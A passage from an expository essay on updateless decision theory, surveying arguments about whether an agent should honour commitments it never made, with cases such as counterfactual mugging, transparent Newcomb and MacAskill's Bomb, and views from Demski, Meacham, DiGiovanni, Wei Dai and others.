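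This benefactor breaks the fairness assumption that Demski and colleagues use in their proofs, because she rewards agents for how they come to act, regardless of what they do. But binding can provide different evidence from acting even when nobody predicts anything. In an example from Finnveden, Alice and Bob each choose between a successor that never pays and one that follows updateless EDT. Each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Two updateless successors would almost certainly choose alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will pick the updateless one, and her own pick is no evidence about his.

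An updateless successor would pay, because its paying is evidence that Bob's successor also pays if the two are of the same type. Under her prior, Alice expects 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 given that her successor pays. But when she chooses a successor, at an earlier point, she expects $5 from Bob's side whichever one she picks. A successor that never pays is therefore worth $5 to her and an updateless one $4, so she picks the one that never pays. She would pick the updateless one only if doing so raised the chance that Bob picks one too by more than ten percentage points.

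So even an agent that fully trusts its prior may decline to become updateless EDT, because its successor's later choices may correlate with different things than its current choice does. Finnveden thinks an updateless agent would want to replace its later self for the same reason.

Demski replied that proofs of stability always need assumptions. Here, the assumption is that an act has the same correlations as an earlier decision to ensure it. Finnveden called this a big assumption. He asked whether a person programming an AI to do something is correlated with the same agents as the superintelligence that does it a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter. He expected the programmer's choice to correlate mostly with the choices of humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's choice to correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

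### Caring only about one's own branch

The formula for updateless EDT gives a utility to each complete world, so it has no place for indexical values, such as a special concern for *me*. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai wrote that such values aren't reflectively stable, and that updateless decision theory deals with them only by assuming that the agent doesn't have any, although humans seem to.

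A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example of the instability. A selfish agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent has an even chance of becoming either copy, so it values the first option at half a unit and the second at one. After the copying, the chooser prefers the first option. The original agent would therefore give up as much as half a unit of pleasure to bind the chooser to the second.

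So selfish values give an agent a reason to bind itself before a split, but no reason to undo splits that have already happened. Wei Dai distinguishes *freezing* one's values from *rewinding* them. An agent that freezes its values now will keep caring about everyone it later becomes and keep ignoring the copies that separated from it last year. An agent that rewinds its values cares about those copies again, and if it rewinds to before its first observation, it is no longer selfish.

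An EDT agent judges the options by its present values, so it chooses to keep those values fixed. Christiano is inclined to do the same. He would resolve to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but he wouldn't particularly want to reverse earlier changes to his values. He thinks ordinary moral arguments would still favour a good deal of generosity towards past copies. A person might instead conclude that the earlier changes were a mistake, but that is a judgement about values, which EDT can't settle.

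Freezing also changes what kind of selfishness the agent has. Someone suggested to Wei Dai that a selfish person could adopt updateless decision theory at any moment by fixing a utility function that counts only the people now in exactly their situation. Wei Dai agreed that this works, but said that the person would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think about it for a long time first. The person remains updateful until they decide. An agent that cares only about the instance making the present choice doesn't care what later instances do, so it values every policy equally and would decline to self-modify if there were any fee.

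### Agents without a single prior

The discussion so far concerns an agent with one prior that maximizes one utility function. Soto doubts that real agents are like this. He describes them as collections of rules of thumb that survived because they worked, and he considers complete updatelessness very unlikely to emerge from such a process. The updatelessness that does emerge is limited to particular areas. For example, people who insist on punishing a wrong even when doing so can no longer benefit them are partly updateless about punishment.

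Soto suggests a more realistic model, in which a small, slow reasoner sets policies for a larger, faster one. If the small one decides that paying Omega is right, the large one keeps paying for a long time, whatever it learns. But the small one is learning too, and it may eventually change the policy. Soto also compares full updatelessness to staking everything on one's prior. Gamblers who maximize their expected wealth on each bet tend to go broke sooner than those who stake a limited share, and agents that never revise might die out in the same way. Agents that always revise, however, may lose their resources to others who exploit them, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

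In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth objects to the idea that an agent should be loyal to its prior. Wyeth argues that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it reflects something about the world, and that an updateless agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. After a week of talking to updateless decision theorists, Wyeth also found that they disagreed about how far back an agent's commitments should reach, with some willing to go back to before the agent existed.

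Wyeth instead favours the ordinary successor of EDT, which uses everything the agent currently knows to choose its commitments. It should do well on the Newcomb-like problems the agent expected to face, which Wyeth thinks is a reasonable amount to ask. But an agent that could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation would do so while knowing almost nothing, and would have most of the problems of an updateless one. Even a mature agent might repeatedly rewrite itself in increasingly obscure ways until no tidy theory describes its policy, though Wyeth suspects that one could still work out how it would behave on the problems that matter.

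## Whether an agent that never bound itself should act as if it had

An EDT agent that rewrites itself chooses its successor using its current beliefs, so if it has already seen Omega's coin land tails, its successor will refuse to pay. A fully updateless agent pays even then, as if it had bound itself before the toss, although it may have first heard of Omega a minute ago and never had a chance to commit. Paying is better by $4,950 in expectation before the toss, but refusing is better by $100 once the coin has landed tails. Both figures are correct, so the dispute is about which one should guide an agent that never made a commitment.

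### Blaming the situation

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne didn't think Eve's expulsion from Eden, in the case of Satan's apple, counted against standard decision theory. They blamed her inability to bind herself, since an Eve who could do so would stop after some finite number of pieces. In their words, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes their idea as the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

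Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. Under one possible rule, people who can bind themselves should maximize expected utility, and everyone else should minimize it. This rule gives terrible advice only to agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. So the principle should apply only to rules whose advice depends solely on the agent's beliefs, utilities and available acts.

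Under this principle, neither transparent Newcomb nor the ballpark case would count against EDT, because EDT agents end up poor in them only if they can't bind themselves in advance. CDT would still face the objection that its followers end up poor, because they can't gain by binding themselves in the ordinary Newcomb's problem if the prediction was made before they were born.

Meacham considers a version of transparent Newcomb that seems to turn the charge of predictable poverty against EDT. The agent comes into existence already knowing what is in both boxes, so it never has a chance to bind itself first. It takes both boxes and is probably poor. Meacham replies that the charge applies only to agents who expect beforehand to do better by one choice and then make the other, and this agent never expected to gain by leaving the small box.

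### The comparison with mixed acts

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. His argument starts from a different problem, *Death in Damascus*, in which a man knows that Death has used a very reliable forecast to write down the city where they will meet tomorrow. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo. If he follows CDT and decides on Damascus, he expects Death to be there and prefers Aleppo, but once he decides on Aleppo, he prefers Damascus. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts between the two cities, an hour from either, with five hours left before nightfall. He keeps turning back and wastes four hours in the desert.

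The difficulty tends to disappear if the man can let a chance event choose for him, which is called a *mixed act*. If he tosses a coin that Death can't predict, he survives half the time. A defender of CDT could therefore say that the wasted hours don't count against the theory, since they affect only people without such a coin.

Meacham finds this implausible because a man with such a coin faces a different problem, in which he has more options and Death is worse at predicting him. Omniscience would also be useful, but that doesn't excuse a rule that gives bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient. Similarly, an agent that can bind itself has more options, so its success isn't evidence about whether EDT gives good advice to an agent that can't.

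He accepts the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against any particular rule if no rule could avoid it without binding the agent. But some rules do avoid these results. For example, an agent disposed to leave the small box gets the million without binding itself.

Greene agrees that blaming an agent's inability to bind itself is a poor excuse. But he think someone who sees rationality as only a matter of choosing the most effective act can consistently accept, without further explanation, that rational agents sometimes end up badly off. Satan's apple is designed so that each act on the way to disaster is the best one available.

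### Rules that recommend themselves

A rule that does not recommend itself needs an excuse. Skyrms asked whether a rule would recommend itself for a whole series of problems, and Meacham makes the question precise. A *perspective* is a set of beliefs and a set of utilities. A rule is *self-recommending* from a perspective if the ways its followers might behave are among those it ranks highest from that perspective.

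EDT without a prior commitment fails this test in transparent Newcomb. Before the agent sees what is in the boxes, EDT ranks the behaviour of a committed one-boxer far above that of an agent who simply follows EDT. Meacham treats this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule.

The test gives a different result once the agent has seen that the large box is full. EDT then favours taking both boxes, so it recommends itself again for this problem. EDT's earlier failure of the test shows that the agent had reason to change its rule before it looked. To show that the agent should now act as if it had done so, one also has to argue that its earlier perspective still matters.

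In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) suggests another way to accept the failure, which is to distinguish a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players do better by following advice such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a utilitarian might do more good by keeping promises without calculating. We can therefore say that taking both boxes is the right act and that a disposition to leave the small box is the right one to have.

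This allows EDT to recommend a different procedure without contradicting itself, but it gives an unbound agent no reason to pay Omega. After the coin lands tails, a disposition to pay this Omega costs $100, just as paying does. The disposition was worth having before the toss, but that again raises the question of why the agent should now use its earlier beliefs.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

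Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, makes those earlier beliefs part of the rule. Its evidential version is updateless EDT with the agent's initial beliefs as the fixed prior, and it also uses the agent's initial utilities. The agent finds the strategy that is best by those beliefs and utilities, then does what it prescribes for the present situation. An agent that first hears of Omega after the coin lands tails therefore pays, because it would initially have favoured a strategy of paying.

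An agent might not remember what it initially believed, or its values might have changed. Meacham has a second version for such cases. The agent uses its present utilities U, and weights each set of initial beliefs c that it might have had by how likely it now thinks it is to have had them. A strategy π then has the value

V(π) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_w c(w | π) U(w)

Neither version requires the agent to have willpower, foresight or a prior plan. This distinguishes Meacham's theory from Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, in which an agent keeps to a plan it has adopted even when another act has come to look better. A resolute agent pays Omega if it planned to, but resolute choice by itself gives no reason to pay to an agent that never considered the matter.

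In Satan's apple, resolute choice is stricter than cohesive decision theory. If Eve planned to stop after a hundred pieces, resolute choice requires her to stop there, while cohesive decision theory only permits it. One more piece would always be slightly better, so no finite number is best, and Meacham allows any strategy that comes close enough. For each piece Satan offers, some acceptable strategy has Eve take it and stop later. She could therefore make a permissible choice every time and still end up taking them all.

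People have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its present ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's present beliefs, the questioner is assuming that the standard theory is right. If they are asking why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, he answers that we have reason to accept it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice.

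By that measure, the theory has drawbacks, as Meacham acknowledges. In its evidential form, it recommends leaving the thousand dollars in transparent Newcomb, and it gives bad advice to a drinker who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 to her, staying home is worth 0, and getting drunk is worth −50. If she thinks she is 90% likely to drink if she goes, EDT values going at −44 and recommends staying home. Cohesive decision theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory evaluates strategies as though she will follow them, even when she has good evidence that she won't.

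Another question is which beliefs count as initial. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent had. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have had with no evidence, and mentions an ideal reasoner's starting beliefs as another possibility. The choice affects what the agent does. If the agent came into existence knowing that the large box was full, its actual first beliefs favour taking both boxes, while beliefs formed without evidence favour taking only the large one.

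Meacham also describes a global version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and judges the whole assignment by one evidence-free prior. Each agent then does its part in a scheme that no one agreed to. If an agent should act on a binding that its earlier self would have made but didn't, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also act on one that everyone would have made.

### Judging decision rules by their results

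Greene reaches similar conclusions by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A decision theorist can run thought experiments much as a pharmacologist runs drug trials, but has to decide what to vary. If the experiment varies the agents' acts and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns an extra thousand dollars. If it varies the theories that agents follow and lets an accurate predictor respond to them, agents with theories that require leaving the small box usually get a million dollars.

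Greene favours varying theories. His *success-first* approach counts a theory as rational if its followers do best once differences in luck, ability and accuracy of belief are removed. He thinks it would be odd if rationality were a further handicap. McClennen likewise called his own work "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

The approach has a precedent in Thomas Schelling's work on games. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. Most people say heads and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule is the rational one, whatever its justification.

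Greene's critics can accept these results. Arntzenius called people who would take one box in the transparent case "insane", and Greene thinks such reactions come from assuming that only acts are worth testing.

For an agent that never bound itself, however, the result depends on when the experiment begins. Greene sets the real chances in each experiment to match the agent's beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, an experiment that starts before the toss includes both heads and tails, and agents disposed to pay end up with $4,950 more on average than agents disposed to refuse. But an agent standing in front of Omega is certain that the coin landed tails. In an experiment that matches its beliefs, every coin lands tails and agents who pay lose $100. Greene's approach supports paying only if the experiment starts earlier, so it also relies on giving priority to the earlier standpoint.

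### The earlier self as another agent

According to the philosopher Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, your earlier standpoint has no priority over your present one. DiGiovanni, who adopts this view, treats you at one time and you at a later time as different decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. Neither has a better claim to decide for both. On this view, your earlier self affects what is rational for you now only in the way that anyone else you might need to coordinate with does.

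Sleeping Beauty may take a bet on Sunday and another on waking that together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni sees this as two agents each making a reasonable choice. The waking Beauty is choosing only whether to take the second bet, not the whole sequence, and she should do what looks best to her.

This is compatible with binding yourself in advance. If your earlier self can force you to leave the small box, it should. But its intention that you leave the box doesn't force or oblige you to, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

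One objection is that people often follow through on their intentions. DiGiovanni answers that usually nothing relevant changes between forming an intention and acting on it, or the later self has its own motives for following through. Once you have worked up the will to go to the gym, exercising is easier than turning back. If you have promised to keep a secret, your conscience makes you not want to tell. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine feeling anything similar about not taking a thousand dollars in plain view.

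Another objection comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your arm if you later refused to pay the driver. Why not then skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni compares this to a case where your mother, who wants you to live as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you have already survived.

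The comparison is incomplete because the driver's decision to rescue you didn't depend on predicting what your mother would do. If it had, she would be in your position, and someone who thinks you should pay would presumably say that she should burn the money. DiGiovanni would still say that neither of you has a reason to, so the example illustrates his view more than it supports it.

He doesn't claim that everyone is better off *believing* in time-slice rationality, since your earlier self might do well to convince you that updatelessness is correct. He worries that people will then apply their belief in updatelessness where it no longer brings any benefit. They may overestimate what their intentions achieve, or defer to an earlier self that never existed, such as one that wondered whether it would be born.

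In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he considers someone who takes it as a basic principle that we should make the choices that are best according to some fixed prior. He admits he can't call this person wrong, but he doesn't share the principle, and he thinks arguments from sure losses were supposed to persuade people who don't already hold it.

### Resolutions nobody made

Wei Dai pressed DiGiovanni on this in the comments on that essay. He argued that agents often have reason to make themselves updateless and that their descendants stay that way, so eventually most moments in the lives of agents will belong to agents that stopped updating long ago. Dai found it strange that almost no one would be updating on their own place in the world if doing so is philosophically correct.

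DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, whereas nobody bound him, so he isn't surprised that a different choice is best for him. This seems right. Most people in a building may owe rent because they signed leases, but that doesn't mean a visitor owes any. DiGiovanni also rejected the suggestion that he should weigh what might have happened, saying "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds".

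Dai then offered a more difficult case. Someone who isn't yet sure that updatelessness is a good idea resolves that, if they ever decide it is, they will become updateless by the prior they hold now, not by whatever they believe when they decide. Nothing seems to stop them from carrying this out. But when they do decide, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about updatelessness. That they didn't is "simply a mistake or historical accident", so they might wonder why they shouldn't act as though they had.

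The same reasoning could take this person back past fifteen, to a prior from before they had observed anything. They would then be fully updateless without ever having actually made a commitment.

DiGiovanni answered that there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical younger self, choosing between plans before knowing how things would turn out, might have chosen differently, but DiGiovanni doesn't have that perspective now. To show that he is making a mistake, someone would have to show that he doesn't have the information he updates on. He also doubted that the original resolution would achieve much if its purpose was to keep cooperating with others who had similar beliefs when it was made, because by the time the person acts on it, their choice may correlate much less with the choices of those others.

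Another reader asked why a person's present self should be able to bind them forever, when nobody would want their ten-year-old self to have had that power. This objection counts against honouring resolutions one never actually made and, to some extent, against making binding ones.

Dai argued that people don't run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function. They are moved by philosophical ideas, and he didn't know which prior philosophical work would eventually support. He wasn't claiming that the imaginary resolution should win. He thought DiGiovanni's answer, that an agent should use the prior it has at the time of the change, would be obvious for an agent that does follow EDT. DiGiovanni agreed that humans aren't such agents and saw no conflict with his own view.

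### Testing the whole procedure

Demski defends the earlier standpoint by redefining a decision problem. He thinks the usual philosophical description, which gives an agent's beliefs and available acts at a single moment, describes only a *decision-point*. A full decision problem must also include how an agent could come to be there. He therefore defines it as a process that takes in a decision procedure and produces a world, possibly with some randomness. The process may call the procedure at various decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but it can't inspect the procedure's code.

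In transparent Newcomb, Omega predicts whether the procedure would leave the small box on seeing that the large box is full, and fills the large box only if it would. A procedure's score is the average utility of the resulting worlds. A procedure that leaves the small box scores better because the large box is usually full in those worlds.

Demski also requires *observation calibration*, which means that the beliefs the procedure receives after an observation must match the real probabilities given that observation, in the worlds this procedure tends to produce. If they don't, the agent has been misinformed, and it is unfair to blame its rule for the result.

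The smoking lesion fails this test for a CDT agent that knows its own rule, because people who follow CDT smoke with or without the lesion. Lewis thought decision theory should also be useful to people who lack such self-knowledge. Demski replies that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in this defect.

A stricter kind of calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate in every case where it makes a choice, including those Omega only imagines. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow that it may be part of Omega's hypothetical. This resembles the reasoning about simulations that lets an updateful EDT agent leave the small box. Demski thinks the looser condition covers more problems, and updateless choice is optimal under it. He allows that the two conditions may be equally general.

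The proof of optimality won't persuade a time-slice theorist, because it averages each procedure's score over all the worlds the procedure might produce, which already presupposes the earlier standpoint. Demski also gives an argument that doesn't depend on scores. He suggests that something is an agent because its parts serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide and its heart pumps blood. On this view, an agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, so good advice shouldn't make them work against one another.

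On one precise version of this idea, decisions conflict if a different procedure would be better by the standards of *every* decision-point involved. This can happen when Omega asks for $100 after either result. An updateful agent refuses if it is certain it would have refused after the other result. If it reasons this way after both results, each self misses out on $9,900, so the charge that the agent is working against itself is convincing in this case.

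In the original mugging, however, paying helps the self that sees heads at the expense of the self that sees tails. No procedure is better for both, so refusing involves no conflict of this kind. Demski accepts this and allows an agent to refuse if it cares only about utility in the real world, because the result of the coin toss then affects what it ultimately values. His argument therefore supports honouring some commitments the agent never made, without requiring full updatelessness.

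Demski also admits that updateless theories have a drawback that EDT and CDT avoid. EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs and utilities, but an updateless theory also needs a prior, which a decision problem doesn't supply. With the right prior, updateless choice is optimal for any one calibrated problem, but no single updateless procedure is optimal for all of them. Demski considers it a major open question what this prior would be in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain. He suggests that the agent could keep a prior alongside its current beliefs, which would give a form of open-minded updatelessness.

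### Commitment without rationality

Another proposal is to stop treating updatelessness as an account of rational choice. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied accepts that paying the driver after reaching the city is irrational, but recommends committing oneself to do it anyway. He invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and uses "commitment theory" for the study of how to make one's future self depart from those choices.

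This removes the need to claim that an agent can change the past or help people in worlds that don't exist. Schmied regards the commitment as good by definition, but that depends on whose beliefs determine what "would have been good". The promise is well worth making for an agent whose predictors are all still ahead of it. If the agent has just seen the coin land tails and Omega is waiting for the money, the promise costs $100. An EDT agent would agree only to a version that leaves out what it already knows. Schmied gives people a good reason to commit early, but his argument doesn't help someone who is already facing Omega and never committed.

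It is also unclear whether counting to three binds anyone. Schmied compares it to telling yourself to get up early, which often works. DiGiovanni would regard many such promises as intentions that the later self remains free to drop. Schmied doesn't think his own framing is ultimately the best one. In a reply to a reader, he said he prefers roughly updateless EDT.

### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case to show how badly an agent could fare by acting on a commitment it never made. You must take one of two open boxes. *Left* contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. *Right* is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left if she forecast that you would take Right, and left it out if she forecast Left. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she forecast Right. You are the last person in the universe,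 so nobody will ever respond to what you do.

EDT and CDT recommend taking Right, while functional decision theory, and updateless theories in general, recommend taking Left. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his name for the basic requirement that if you are certain what each act will bring, you should take the one that brings the most utility.

Beforehand, however, the calculation favors Left. Suppose the forecast is about what you would do on seeing the bomb, and that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion. If you are disposed to take Right, you almost always find a bomb in Left and pay $100, whereas if you are disposed to take Left, you almost always find it empty and pay nothing. Your chance of burning is then one in a trillion trillion, which adds an expected cost of far less than a cent. An EDT agent would therefore pay nearly $100 beforehand to bind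 itself to Left.

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski compares someone who objects to taking Left after seeing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But a gambler who has lost can't get the stake back, whereas you can still save your life by paying $100 to take Right. The comparison works only if you are committed to the bet, and you never agreed to it.

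The predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you, but Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill's description of the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left. A real bomb then means that the predictor made one of her rare errors, and even an updateless agent takes Right. If the simulation does see a bomb, you may be the simulation. An updateful EDT agent that uses minimal SSA and cares only about what happens to the real person would then take Left as well. The case therefore separates the views only if the predictor uses a method other than simulation.

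The table shows what each view recommends if she does, and if the agent has made no commitment except where stated.

| View | Choice on seeing the bomb | What its defenders have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT, with the Binding Principle | Right | The agent almost always pays $100 that a different disposition would have saved, and they excuse this because it couldn't bind itself |
| Updateful EDT, with time-slice rationality | Right | The agent pays the same $100, and they see nothing to excuse |
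| Separate verdicts on acts and dispositions | Right | The disposition that was best to have beforehand leads to the wrong act |
| Resolute choice | Left if it planned to, otherwise Right | Whether the agent should burn depends on whether it happened to make a plan |
| Success-first theory, tested from before the forecast | Left | The most successful rule can require certain death |
| Cohesive decision theory and updateless EDT | Left | The agent dies to save $100 because of a commitment it never made |
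| Commitment theory, after the great commitment | Left | The agent keeps a promise they themselves call irrational to carry out |

Schmied imagines the last of these agents weeping in front of the boxes, wishing it could take Right, and finally taking Left out of loyalty to its past self. He says it is an empirical question whether a real person could do this.

Dai himself had trouble answering an agent that cares only about itself. A reader remarked that such a person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, so choosing Right only shows that they failed to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed, but said the person could reply that they never made the commitment and that, given their values, Right is now rational. He didn't know how to answer this without showing that something is wrong with such selfish values.

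Even an updateless agent takes Left only if it is almost certain, under its prior, that the predictor can be trusted. Suppose it assigns prior probability k to her being a fraud who plants a bomb whatever she forecasts. A disposition to take Left then has an expected cost of about k × $1 billion, while a disposition to take Right costs $100. If k is above one in ten million, the updateless agent also takes Right and pays the $100.
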